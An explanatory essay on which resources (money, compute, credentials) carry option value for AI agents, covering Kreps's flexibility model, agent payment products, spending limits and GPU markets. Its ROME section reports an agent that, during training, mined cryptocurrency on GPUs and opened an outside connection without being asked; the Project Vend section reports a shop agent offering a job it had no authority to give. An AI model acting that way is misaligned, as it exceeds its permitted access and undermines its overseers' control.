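# Which resources carry the most option value for software agents

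## What option value means for an agent's resources

A software agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with some freedom over the steps it takes. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, searches, compares fares and fills in the forms. To do this, it needs a connection to the airline's site, a way to pay and perhaps a login to a frequent-flyer account. These are all resources, which are anything an agent can hold or use that widens what it can do.

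Six resources make up much of what agents use. Money is a balance the agent can spend, in a bank account or on a payment card. Compute is processor time, especially on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models). A credential is a password, key or token that makes a system accept its holder as authorised. Network access is a connection to other computers, and persistent memory is storage that lasts from one task to the next. Human relationships are connections to people who will answer the agent's messages, act on its requests or vouch for it.

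An agent that already knows its task needs whatever the task requires, so comparing resources is trivial. But many agents wait for instructions that nobody has written yet. For them, the useful measure is option value, which is the expected benefit of being able to choose how to use a resource after learning the task. A traveller arriving in a strange town is usually better off with $20 in cash than with a $20 lunch voucher, even if they eat lunch either way.

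### Choosing between menus

The model behind this idea comes from economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options today and will take one option from it later. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak. One restaurant serves only steak, another only salad, and a third serves both. If she were sure she would want steak, she would see no advantage in the restaurant that serves both over the one that serves only steak. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both to each of the others, the natural explanation is that she is unsure what she will want. Kreps proved a theorem that formalizes this explanation, showing that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future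 tastes.

The theorem comes with a formula. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes the value of a menu A in essentially this way:

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) × max uₛ(x), with the maximum taken over the items x in A

Here s stands for a possible future need, μ(s) for its probability, and uₛ(x) for what item x is worth if that need arises. To get the value of a menu, we multiply the probability of each need by the worth of the best item for it, then add up the results. Suppose the diner thinks she will want steak with probability 0.6 and salad with probability 0.4, and that the dish she wants is worth 1 to her and the other dish nothing. The steak restaurant is then worth 0.6, the salad restaurant 0.4, and the restaurant with both 1.

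On this account, a long menu has no value in itself. Ahn and Sarver assume as an axiom that adding an option makes a menu better only if there is some chance the person will choose it. A dish nobody will ever order adds nothing, and neither does a second copy of a dish already on the menu, even if a coin toss between the two sometimes lands on the copy.

For a software agent, the menu is everything the agent can do with the resources it holds, and the future needs are the tasks it may face. The probabilities of those tasks make up its task distribution. Nothing in the formula requires the program to want anything, since the worth of an outcome can simply be its worth to the person who assigned the task. The option value of a resource then follows by subtraction:

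option value = V(menu with the resource) − V(menu without it) − cost of holding it

Because the option value of a resource is calculated by subtraction, it depends on what else the agent already holds. The same resource can be worth a lot to an agent with nothing and worthless to one that holds a good substitute. Some resources, such as a payment card and a connection to a shop, are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

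The cost of holding a resource covers fees and upkeep, and it should also cover risk. Kreps's model assumes that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one, which rules out temptation, though a dieter may prefer a restaurant without a dessert trolley. The nearest counterpart for software is a resource that makes a damaging mistake more likely just by being available, such as a login that can delete a database. The formula for V omits that risk unless it is included in the cost of holding.

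Option value in Kreps's sense differs from the value of a financial option, which is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price up to, or on, a certain date. A financial option's value depends on how the asset's price may move. In Kreps's sense, the uncertainty is about which task will arrive, and no contract, fixed price or market is needed. In both cases the holder can learn something before deciding whether to act, but the pricing formulas of finance do not apply to a login or a friendly contact.

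### Three tasks and three resources

Take an agent that has network access and nothing else. One of three tasks will arrive, each with probability 1/3, and each is worth 1 if the agent completes it and 0 if it does not:

- buy a dataset that costs $50;
- run a computing job that takes 10 GPU-hours, which the agent can rent at $3 an hour;
- correct a record that only one login opens.

An agent with $50 can buy the dataset if that task comes up, or rent the GPUs for $30 if the computing job does, but it can't pay to open the record, so the $50 is worth 2/3. If the agent had ten GPU-hours instead, it could do only the computing job, and with the login it could only open the record, so each of these is worth 1/3.

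The GPU-hours and the login are each worth 1/3 on their own. If the agent already has the $50, the login still adds 1/3, but the GPU-hours add nothing, because the money already covers the only task they serve.

Changing the task distribution changes the ranking again. If the record task has probability 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the value of the $50 falls to 0.4 and the value of the login rises to 0.6.

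| What the agent holds | Three equally likely tasks | Record task at 0.6, others at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 10 GPU-hours | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| The login | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| $50 and 10 GPU-hours | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| $50 and the login | 1 | 1 |
| 10 GPU-hours and the login | 2/3 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability of the record task, the login is worth p and the money is worth 1 − p, so the login is worth more only when p is above one half. More generally, no complete ranking of resources holds for every task distribution.

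The GPU-hours have zero option value only if a single task arrives and leftover money counts as worthless. If the dataset and the computing job both came up before anyone topped up the balance, the agent would need $80, so its $50 would cover only one of them unless it already had the GPU-hours. If only the computing job came up, an agent with the GPU-hours would finish with $50 and one without them would finish with $20, so the GPU-hours would have value if the extra $30 had any later use. Network access matters even more, because without it the agent could neither pay a seller nor reach the record.

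The money is also worth more because the agent can spend it after learning the task. If the agent had to commit the $50 to the dataset or the GPUs beforehand, the money would be worth 1/3, the same as the GPU-hours. Being able to wait adds another 1/3. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) relate the value of flexibility more generally to the amount of information a decision maker expects to receive. They had in mind decisions to hold liquid assets or delay an irreversible investment. An agent gains nothing from keeping its options open if it will learn nothing more before it must act.

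### Where the probabilities come from

The example gives the probability of each task. In real cases these probabilities are unknown, and Sadowski shows that they can't be inferred from an operator's choices alone. An operator who keeps buying credentials for an agent may expect many tasks that need them, or only a few valuable ones. Kreps's formula multiplies each task's probability by its worth, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every menu's value unchanged. For example, the right-hand column of the table follows from probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with every task worth 1, but also from three equally likely tasks worth 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8.

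Sadowski's remedy is to observe how choices change with news. In his example, a retailer's contract with a supplier may let it choose later between a large and a small order. Before the order is final, the retailer learns whether consumer confidence is high or low. Suppose the probability of strong demand is 2/3 when confidence is high and 1/3 when it is low. Those probabilities can then be inferred from the retailer's preferences among contracts, including contracts whose terms depend on the news. If the probability is 2/3 whatever the news, the two conditions reduce to one equation and the probabilities cannot be inferred. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski 2013), the published version of the work, starts from the same defect in the standard model.

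Ahn and Sarver instead combine a person's choice of menu with a record of what they later pick from it. This approach suits software agents fairly well because they usually leave logs. Counting the past tasks in those logs gives a rough task distribution, but only for an agent whose future work resembles its past work. Someone still has to judge how much each task is worth.

The same combination of data can also reveal a need that nobody foresaw. Suppose adding an option to a menu did not make the menu more attractive to a person beforehand, but she later picks that option, and not merely to break a tie. Then she overlooked something when she chose the menu. An operator who values an agent's resources against a list of its likely tasks will make the same kind of error. The estimate leaves out whatever a resource would contribute to tasks missing from the list, and the operator cannot tell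 from the list how large that contribution is.

### Generality, storability, convertibility, revocability

Nobody can list every task an agent might face, so it helps to have properties of a resource that one can judge without the full formula. One such property is generality, the share of possible future tasks that a resource helps with, weighted by how likely each task is. A kitchen knife is far more general than a cherry stoner. In the example, the $50 has a generality of 2/3, which equals its option value only because all three tasks are worth the same. A resource that helps with only one rare task can still be the best one to hold if that task is worth enough.

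Storability is how much of a resource's usefulness survives until the agent needs it. Tinned beans, for example, keep for years, while fresh fish keeps for only a day or two. A resource can lose a different share of its option value than of its quantity. If a monthly charge reduced the $50 to $35, the agent could still rent the GPUs but could no longer buy the dataset, so a 30% loss of money would halve the option value.

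Convertibility is how quickly, and with how little loss of value, an agent can exchange one resource for another or use it to obtain another. A banknote buys almost anything at once, while the owner of a gift card who wants something else must find a buyer and usually accept a discount. In the example, money converts into GPU-hours at $3 each, but converting GPU-hours back into money may be harder. Ten GPU-hours resold at the full price would bring in $30, which is not enough for the dataset. Twenty would bring in $60 and be worth as much as the $50 was. If the resale price were halved, or the sale took a week when the task is due tomorrow, the extra GPU-hours would be useless again.

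Revocability is how easily someone else can take the resource away. An employer can take back a company car but not the employee's ability to drive. If there is a one-in-four chance that an administrator cancels the login before the task arrives, whichever task it is, the login's option value drops from 1/3 to 1/4. The drop is larger if cancellation is most likely when the agent would use the login, which is plausible where unusual use draws an administrator's attention. A second login to the same record, worthless in the earlier example, has some value if an administrator might cancel one and leave the other.

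### Money held for no particular purpose

Economists had a version of this idea for money decades before Kreps. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes gave several reasons for holding cash. One, which he called the precautionary motive, is to be ready for sudden expenses, unforeseen bargains, and later debts fixed in money. He also listed, among the reasons for saving, the enjoyment of "a sense of independence and the power to do things", even without a definite plan. That is close to option value, though Keynes was describing a satisfaction that people feel, while Kreps's formula counts only what the money is eventually used for.

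Keynes also identified two conditions that weaken the motive, and both fit the definition of option value. The first is being able to borrow cheaply and reliably at the moment of need, for instance through an overdraft. The purchases are then already on the person's menu, so holding cash adds little. The second is having to give up a profitable asset to hold cash, which is a cost of holding, although Keynes suspected that this mattered little unless the cost changed a great deal. For a software agent, quick approval from its operator works like an overdraft. If the operator approves every reasonable purchase within seconds, a balance of the agent's own hardly widens its menu, but the same balance is worth far more if approval takes two days and the tasks are urgent.

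## Money held and spent by agents

Money helps an agent only when it can be exchanged for something a task needs, such as time on someone's GPUs. Its value as a general reserve therefore depends on how many sellers accept it, how quickly they do so, and how much value the agent loses in the exchange.

### Saleableness

Menger's *On the Origins of Money* (1892) gives the classic account of saleability. Buying and selling prices differ, so someone who buys a book or a coat and tries to sell it a minute later in the same market will usually lose money. A dealer in corn or cotton at an organised market loses a few pence on the total, a dealer with a large stock of silk loses a considerable percentage, and an owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings does far worse. Menger called a good more saleable the more easily its owner can dispose of it, at any convenient time, at or near the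 current purchase price.

Menger used this to explain how money could arise without a law or an agreement. Suppose a trader has goods that few people want, and nobody who wants them owns what he needs. He benefits from swapping them for something more saleable, even if he has no use for it, because he can then trade more easily for what he needs. As other traders do the same, the most saleable goods become more saleable still, until everyone accepts them. Whoever holds such a good then has, in Menger's words, "assured control over every commodity to be had on the market".

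Money is general because it helps with any task for which someone sells the missing part. It also stores well. Menger listed durability, storage cost and the rate of interest among the factors in whether a good will still sell later, and precious metals did well on the first two. A bank balance costs even less to store than gold, though inflation and lost interest reduce what it will buy. Money also ranks highest on convertibility, almost by definition, since convertibility is close to what Menger meant by saleableness.

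Menger's account also shows why holding money matters most when time is short. An agent that learns of a task in the morning and must finish it by evening has to buy at once. Menger pointed out that people make such forced purchases every day and hardly notice, because money buys most things immediately at ordinary prices. But a debtor who must sell a stock of surgical instruments this week will get whatever the first buyer offers. An agent that holds only GPU-hours and must buy a dataset today is in the same position.

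### Where an agent's money stops working

Menger lists political and customary limits on exchange among the factors that determine how saleable a good is. In his examples these limits apply to particular goods, but for software agents they also apply to the buyer.

Banks open accounts for people and companies, not programs, so an "agent's account" is an account that the agent operates in a person's or company's name. Banks also require proof of identity for their "know your customer" (KYC) checks, and an agent has no such proof of its own.

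Cryptocurrency is a partial exception. A wallet on a blockchain (a shared public ledger of transfers) is essentially a secret key, which a program can generate without anyone's permission. The agent still has to get money into the wallet, though, and the exchanges that convert bank money into cryptocurrency generally check identity too.

Someone else can usually freeze an agent's balance. A bank can block an account, and the owner can cancel a card. Most agent payments on blockchains use USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer, Circle, promises to redeem each token for one dollar. Circle can block an address from moving USDC. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) notes that every USDC payment on Base, a network that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase controls, depends on both Circle and Coinbase.

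Merchants can also reject an agent's money unintentionally. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, some websites block purchases by software, and fraud filters may decline legitimate ones. The same $50 is therefore somewhat harder for an agent to spend than for a person.

An agent cannot legitimately buy some of the things it may need. A colleague who approves a request because the agent paid for it has taken a bribe, and the approval is no longer evidence that the request deserved it. A hospital may not sell its patients' records to the highest bidder. Criminals do sell stolen logins and data, but the agent's owner would be held responsible for buying them. A larger balance doesn't help with tasks like these, and in the three-task example, $5,000 would be worth no more than $50.

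### How an agent pays in 2026

One route uses the owner's own card. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, works as follows:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent assembles a purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a face or fingerprint scan.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
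5. The merchant charges the token, and neither the merchant nor the agent receives the real card number.

The user keeps the card's usual protections, including the right to dispute a charge for a defective item. OpenAI has started with adult subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States.

Navoka, a service from the payments company Wirex, gives each agent its own bank account number, debit card and stablecoin wallets, separate from the user's personal accounts, The Paypers reported. The user sets spending limits, daily caps, and lists of allowed merchants and countries, and Wirex checks these rules each time the agent uses the card. The agent can't change the rules, and a payment that breaks them waits for the user's approval. The user can also freeze the card at any time.

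Neither route suits very small payments. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about $0.30. For a one-cent data request, the fee would be thirty times the price. Menger listed divisibility as one of the causes of saleableness, and money spent by card is not divisible at this scale.

The x402 protocol fills that gap. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers reserved for payments and that sites hardly used. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the exchange:

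1. The agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the payment terms.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a message that authorises a transfer of that amount.
4. The agent sends the same request again with the signed message attached.
5. The server checks the signature, usually through a facilitator, a service that handles payments for it.
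6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
7. The server delivers the data with a receipt.

The facilitator generally pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas. The agent needs no account with the seller and no password, so money replaces a credential it would otherwise have needed. Dune, which sells blockchain data, sells queries to agents that have no Dune account through a similar protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol.

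EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) notes that the x402 protocol neither limits how much an agent may spend nor confirms that the seller delivered. The owner's limits have to apply before signing, because a signed message effectively commits the payment. In the AgentCore payments service from Amazon's cloud division, a developer gives each session a budget and an expiry time, and the service checks every proposed payment against the budget before signing it.

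Agents can earn money as well as spend it. An agent with compute can mine cryptocurrency, and access to an inbox can also lead to money, but paid work is the most obvious way. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* describes Visa CLI, an experimental wallet that lets agents do paid tasks and receive a dollar stablecoin. Visa's example is a $10 job to make a 15-second video advertisement. The owner must add a US Visa card to vouch for the agent, so an identity check is still required even when the card isn't used for payment.

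### How much money moves this way

Blockchains are public, so outsiders can count x402 payments. Hodge (2026) did this for TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, in *Who's Actually Paying?* He found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three networks since May 2025, or about 26 cents each, and concluded that most of this did not come from AI agents. Any script can make an x402 payment, and a script's payment looks exactly like an agent's.

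Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or roughly $1.9 million. A stricter test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Payers who met it accounted for 0.6% of the $25.62 million, or roughly $154,000.

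Even the looser test may miss real agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent which repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would look like a script. The dollar threshold is a bigger worry, because an agent that buys $5 reports would never count. TFTC cites an estimate from the analysis firm Chainalysis that payments above $1 make up 95% of x402's value on Base. If that is right, the threshold probably excludes most of the money before any other test applies. The $1.9 million is best read as an upper estimate for agents that make tiny payments.

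Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, measured how much of the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They examined 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026, tracing who had funded each wallet and where the receipts went. In 21.2% of settlements, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. These settlements made up 54% of the value. Another 63.8% of settlements stayed within a group of linked wallets.

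Three wallets made 27 million of the payments, nearly all to themselves, and stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In another case, one funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single collection address. That address sent 98% of what it received back to the funder.

Such traffic is cheap to produce because the facilitators pay the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees. They put independent commerce between $188,000, the amount that was shown to have reached a service in the public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be fictitious. Payments within linked groups are not necessarily fake, since a company that keeps wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern.

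Keyrock, a trading firm that OpenZeppelin cites, counted $73 million over 176 million transactions in a year. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives about $15.0 million since May 2025 after adjustments. Raw totals vary with which payments each analyst includes, and adjusted totals vary with which payments each considers real.

Sellers matter more than payments for option value. Base's main catalogue advertised 25,163 resources, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The researchers also sent a request to each of the 910 listed sites, and 474 returned a live price. An agent that can pay only through x402 therefore has far fewer sellers to choose from than one with a debit card, whatever its balance.

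A reserve of money can be valuable to an agent even on days when nobody spends it, and most agents don't yet hold one. The small flows therefore don't show that money is worth little to agents.

### A shop with a cash balance

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff called the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and which warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes to track its cash, talk to customers on Slack, set prices, and use email to contact suppliers and ask people to restock the fridge.

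Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the first run describes how the agent Claudius lost money running a shop. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began to take orders for "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's net value fell most sharply after it bought a batch that it later sold at a loss. It gave discount codes to customers who asked nicely, and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

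Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the US, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Kreps's formula values a menu by the best item on it for each need, which assumes that the agent will choose that item. In the Irn-Bru offer, Claudius had the money and a buyer but passed up $85 of profit, less any delivery cost. The formula overstates what a balance is worth to an agent that chooses badly. This problem is worse for money than for most resources because money can buy so many things, including stock that will sell at a loss. A login that opens only one record leaves much less room for error.

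The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers with a web browser, and collect payment from customers before ordering. By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. One message records $408.75 in revenue, about twice the target, and $2,649.20 so far towards a quarterly goal of $15,000. It also lists the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small.

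Anthropic changed several things at once, and its staff had also begun to tire of pressing the shop for bargains, so it's hard to say what turned the shop around. The staff credit the new procedures, especially a rule that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. They doubt that a second agent, which they appointed as chief executive, helped much. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

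Claudius needed more than money to run the shop. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When a staff member reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It dropped the offer when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. It was also ready to agree a price for onions months ahead, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

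Even in the later phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers itself. Claudius could plan a purchase, but a human had to make it, so the cash balance was in practice closer to a budget than to money Claudius could spend directly.

### A balance, or permission to spend

Companies that sell wallets to agents think the balance should be the agent's own. Wirex argues for Navoka on the grounds that separate accounts keep the agent away from its owner's personal money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues instead that agents may need only permission to spend money, without holding any. In that arrangement, the company's treasury department keeps the cash, and software can make approved purchases. Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins are then just ways to make payments that the rules already allow.

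The products on sale lie between these positions.

| Service | Where the money is | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user's own card | The user approves each purchase |
| Visa CLI | The owner's stablecoin wallet | The owner approves each payment by default |
| Navoka | An account assigned to the agent | Preset rules, with approval for exceptions |
| AgentCore payments | A connected stablecoin wallet | A budget and expiry time for each session |

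Whether cash is worth more than permission to spend depends on the tasks. If the earlier agent facing three equally likely tasks had permission to spend up to $50 on GPU rental instead of $50 in cash, the permission would be worth 1/3. If the owner added the dataset seller to the list, it would be worth 2/3, the same as cash. Permission matches cash as long as the list covers whatever the agent needs or the owner can extend it in time, as in the overdraft case. Cash is worth more when the agent needs something that isn't on the list, but those are also the purchases an owner most wants to see before they are made.

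An agent that holds cash can save what it doesn't spend for the next task, and it can build up a balance if it earns money. With a temporary permission to spend, the agent loses access to any unspent amount when the permission expires.

Both sides have a fair point about cost. A shared treasury can tie up less money than giving each agent its own. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each has a one-in-ten chance of needing $500 on a given day. Giving every agent $500 ties up $100,000. A shared treasury would pay out $10,000 on an average day, and $20,000 would cover almost any day if the agents' needs are independent.

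An agent with a prepaid wallet of $500 and no credit can't lose more than $500, even if every spending rule fails, whereas an agent that draws on the treasury can lose as much as faulty rules let through. For a small firm with a few agents, that limit seems worth the idle cash. The case for giving agents permission to draw on the treasury instead gets stronger as their number grows.

### Limits on one payment and on many

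Either arrangement needs spending limits, and the simplest limit applies to a single payment. The software checks the amount, the merchant and perhaps the country, then accepts or refuses the payment without considering earlier ones. Under a cap of $20 per payment, an agent can still spend $1,900 by making 100 payments of $19. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports this gap in the wallets that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced for agents. Their controls cover individual payments, and application developers have to handle sequences of payments themselves.

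Small automated payments make the gap worse. Hodge observes that they are small enough to avoid almost every alarm for large amounts but frequent enough to set off almost every alarm for frequency, so controls designed for human shoppers miss payments they should flag and flag payments they should allow.

The obvious fix is a running total, which requires the checking software to remember earlier payments. Navoka's daily cap keeps a total for one day and AgentCore's budget for one session, but then the count restarts. A cap of $100 a day therefore permits about $3,000 a month. Spending also adds up across agents. Visa lets one card be used to vouch for up to 25 agents, and if each had its own cap of $100 a day, the group could spend $2,500 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. To limit total spending, someone has to add up payments over the whole period, across every agent and every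 wallet that draws on the same owner's money.

Even when spending is totaled correctly, a dollar cap can't catch problems that don't depend on the amount spent. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, gives the example of ten purchases that each follow the rules but together leave a company dependent on one supplier or spread its confidential data across several services. It proposes that software judge each purchase against the history of earlier ones, including commitments that never appear as spending, such as renewal clauses. Thoughtworks would let agents make small, well-defined purchases freely and keep human approval for irreversible ones, whatever their price.

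Project Vend's onion contract would have fixed a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with the shop paying the customer the difference if the market price in January was higher. Signing required no payment, so a payment limit would not have stopped it. If the price had then doubled to $1.30, the shop would have owed $260.

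## Compute and what it can be exchanged for

Compute helps with a very wide range of software tasks, but an agent can't save unused hours for later. An agent that rents a GPU for a month and leaves it idle has nothing at the end, whereas it could still spend nearly all of $50 left in an account for that month.

### What compute buys

Every step an agent takes uses compute, because a model has to generate the text of each decision and command. More GPU time allows more steps, which the agent can use for a longer job or for several parallel attempts at the same job. If an agent fixes a certain kind of software bug on one try in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The extra tries help only if the agent can tell which of them worked, for instance by running the program's tests.

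GPU time can also be used to run more copies of the agent. A copy consists of the agent's software and the same model weights (the numbers learned in training), loaded onto another machine. The number of GPUs each copy needs depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 GB of memory and fits on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s.

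The same GPUs can run a model or train one, and can switch between the two in the middle of a job. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how the team built a coding agent called ROME, partly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Most attempts end quickly but a few take longer, which leaves many GPUs idle. Because idle GPU time can't be recovered, the team's system starts every GPU on attempts, moves some to training once enough results have come in, and moves them back after the weights change.

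Compute doesn't help with every software task. More GPUs won't open the record in the three-task example, and they add little to a job that mostly waits for a person to reply. The hardware also has to suit the work. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, ran one cryptocurrency-mining calculation on several chips. An RTX 3090, a gaming card, did about 2.85 million units of work a second. An eight-core server processor did 1,283, so it would need about three months to match an hour on the gaming card.

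### Forms of compute that keep

A reservation is a claim on machine time at a later date. Amazon's cloud division sells prepaid blocks of H100 time, which IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists at $5.97 per GPU-hour. A reservation lasts until its date, and the reserved time then runs out whether or not the agent uses it. It suits an agent that knows when work will arrive but not what the work will be.

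Reservations are worth most when GPUs are scarce. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rises from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a customer who signed in October was paying 28% less than one who signed in March. Providers had no on-demand capacity left to rent, and customers who had some kept it even at the higher prices. Keynes's point about overdrafts applies here too, since people keep machines they may not need this week when they can't count on renting one within minutes.

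Waiting instead of committing also costs money. In October 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reported that a customer had leased 128 servers with H200s, the H100's successor, for about 127,000 yuan each per month. That was about 14% more than the quote for the same servers on a five-year contract. The market service interpreted the gap as a premium for quick delivery but warned that the two leases are not directly comparable. Even with quick delivery, the servers needed about 20 days to arrive, so an agent that needed that much compute by the next day would not have had it, even with plenty of money.

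Prepaid credits are a balance that a cloud provider will exchange for machine time. They are more flexible than reserved hours because the holder can decide later when to use them and on which machine. However, they work at only one provider and often expire. They also buy less when rents rise. At the two contract prices above, $1,000 of credit would buy 588 H100-hours in October 2025 but only 426 in March 2026.

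A chip lasts for years, although any hour it sits unused is lost. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year. But owning a chip requires a building, a power supply and someone to install it, so an agent will nearly always rent.

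Finished work, such as a solved problem, a cleaned dataset or a trained model, lasts longest among the things compute can be exchanged for. One phase of training the model ROME processed about 800 billion tokens (fragments of text). The GPU-hours were used up, but the resulting weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Nobody can turn weights back into GPU-hours, though, and a model loses value as better ones appear. An agent that turns its spare compute into a finished product also has to guess what the next task will need.

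### The ROME incident

Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the ROME team to a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the steps that produced the traffic.

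The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. It was not prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The team's account doesn't include a coin, wallet or amount, so readers can't tell whether the mining earned anything or who would have received the proceeds.

The team published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The wider press began covering it in March 2026, when Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

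Press accounts differ on the cause. The team attributed the behaviour to "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization". The phrase is partly contradictory, because "instrumental" usually describes a step towards a goal and a side effect is unintended. The team did not say what goal the mining served, but Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more compute and money would help it finish its tasks. Nothing in the team's description supports that. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* is closer to the paper in reporting that the researchers did not see malicious intent. A model trained on many server scripts, some of them for mining, might have produced the same traffic without any plan for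 the money.

The team responded mainly by changing the training data. It searched its logs for similar problems and sorted them into unsafe actions, failures to stay within limits people had set, and behaviour people could not audit. It then planted such situations in ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing job that nudges the agent to alter protected system files as a shortcut. For each situation, the team produced an example of the agent taking the safe route and used it in later training. Axios also reported tighter restrictions on the model. The team gave no figures for how often the mining had happened or how much the new training reduced it.

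### What an hour of mining earns

The obvious way to turn GPU-hours into money is to rent them out. Compute is becoming a standard good with a published price, like the corn in Menger's examples. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US prices for four Nvidia models, for both on-demand service and interruptible service, in which the provider may take the machine back. Prices still vary widely between providers, though. IntuitionLabs found H100 rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53.

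Renting out a GPU also takes a customer and usually an account in somebody's name, but mining cryptocurrency needs neither. Computers on a blockchain compete to solve a puzzle that protects the ledger, and the network pays the winners in new coins. With a wallet and a network connection, an agent can turn GPU time that would otherwise go unused into coins it can save.

Mining is convenient, but it recovers only a small fraction of the compute's rental value. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3* gives an average profit of about $2 a day over a year, from mining whichever coin paid best each day. That is about $0.08 an hour, or 3% of the $2.74 transaction price. The profit is net of electricity, which a tenant normally pays for through the rent. Adding back the $0.84 a day of electricity listed in MiningBoard's *Nvidia H100 PCIe* raises it to about $0.12 an hour, or 4% of the transaction price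 and 7% of the $1.70 contract price of October 2025. If ROME's GPUs were H100s or similar, its mining probably recovered between 3% and 7% of what the machine time was worth.

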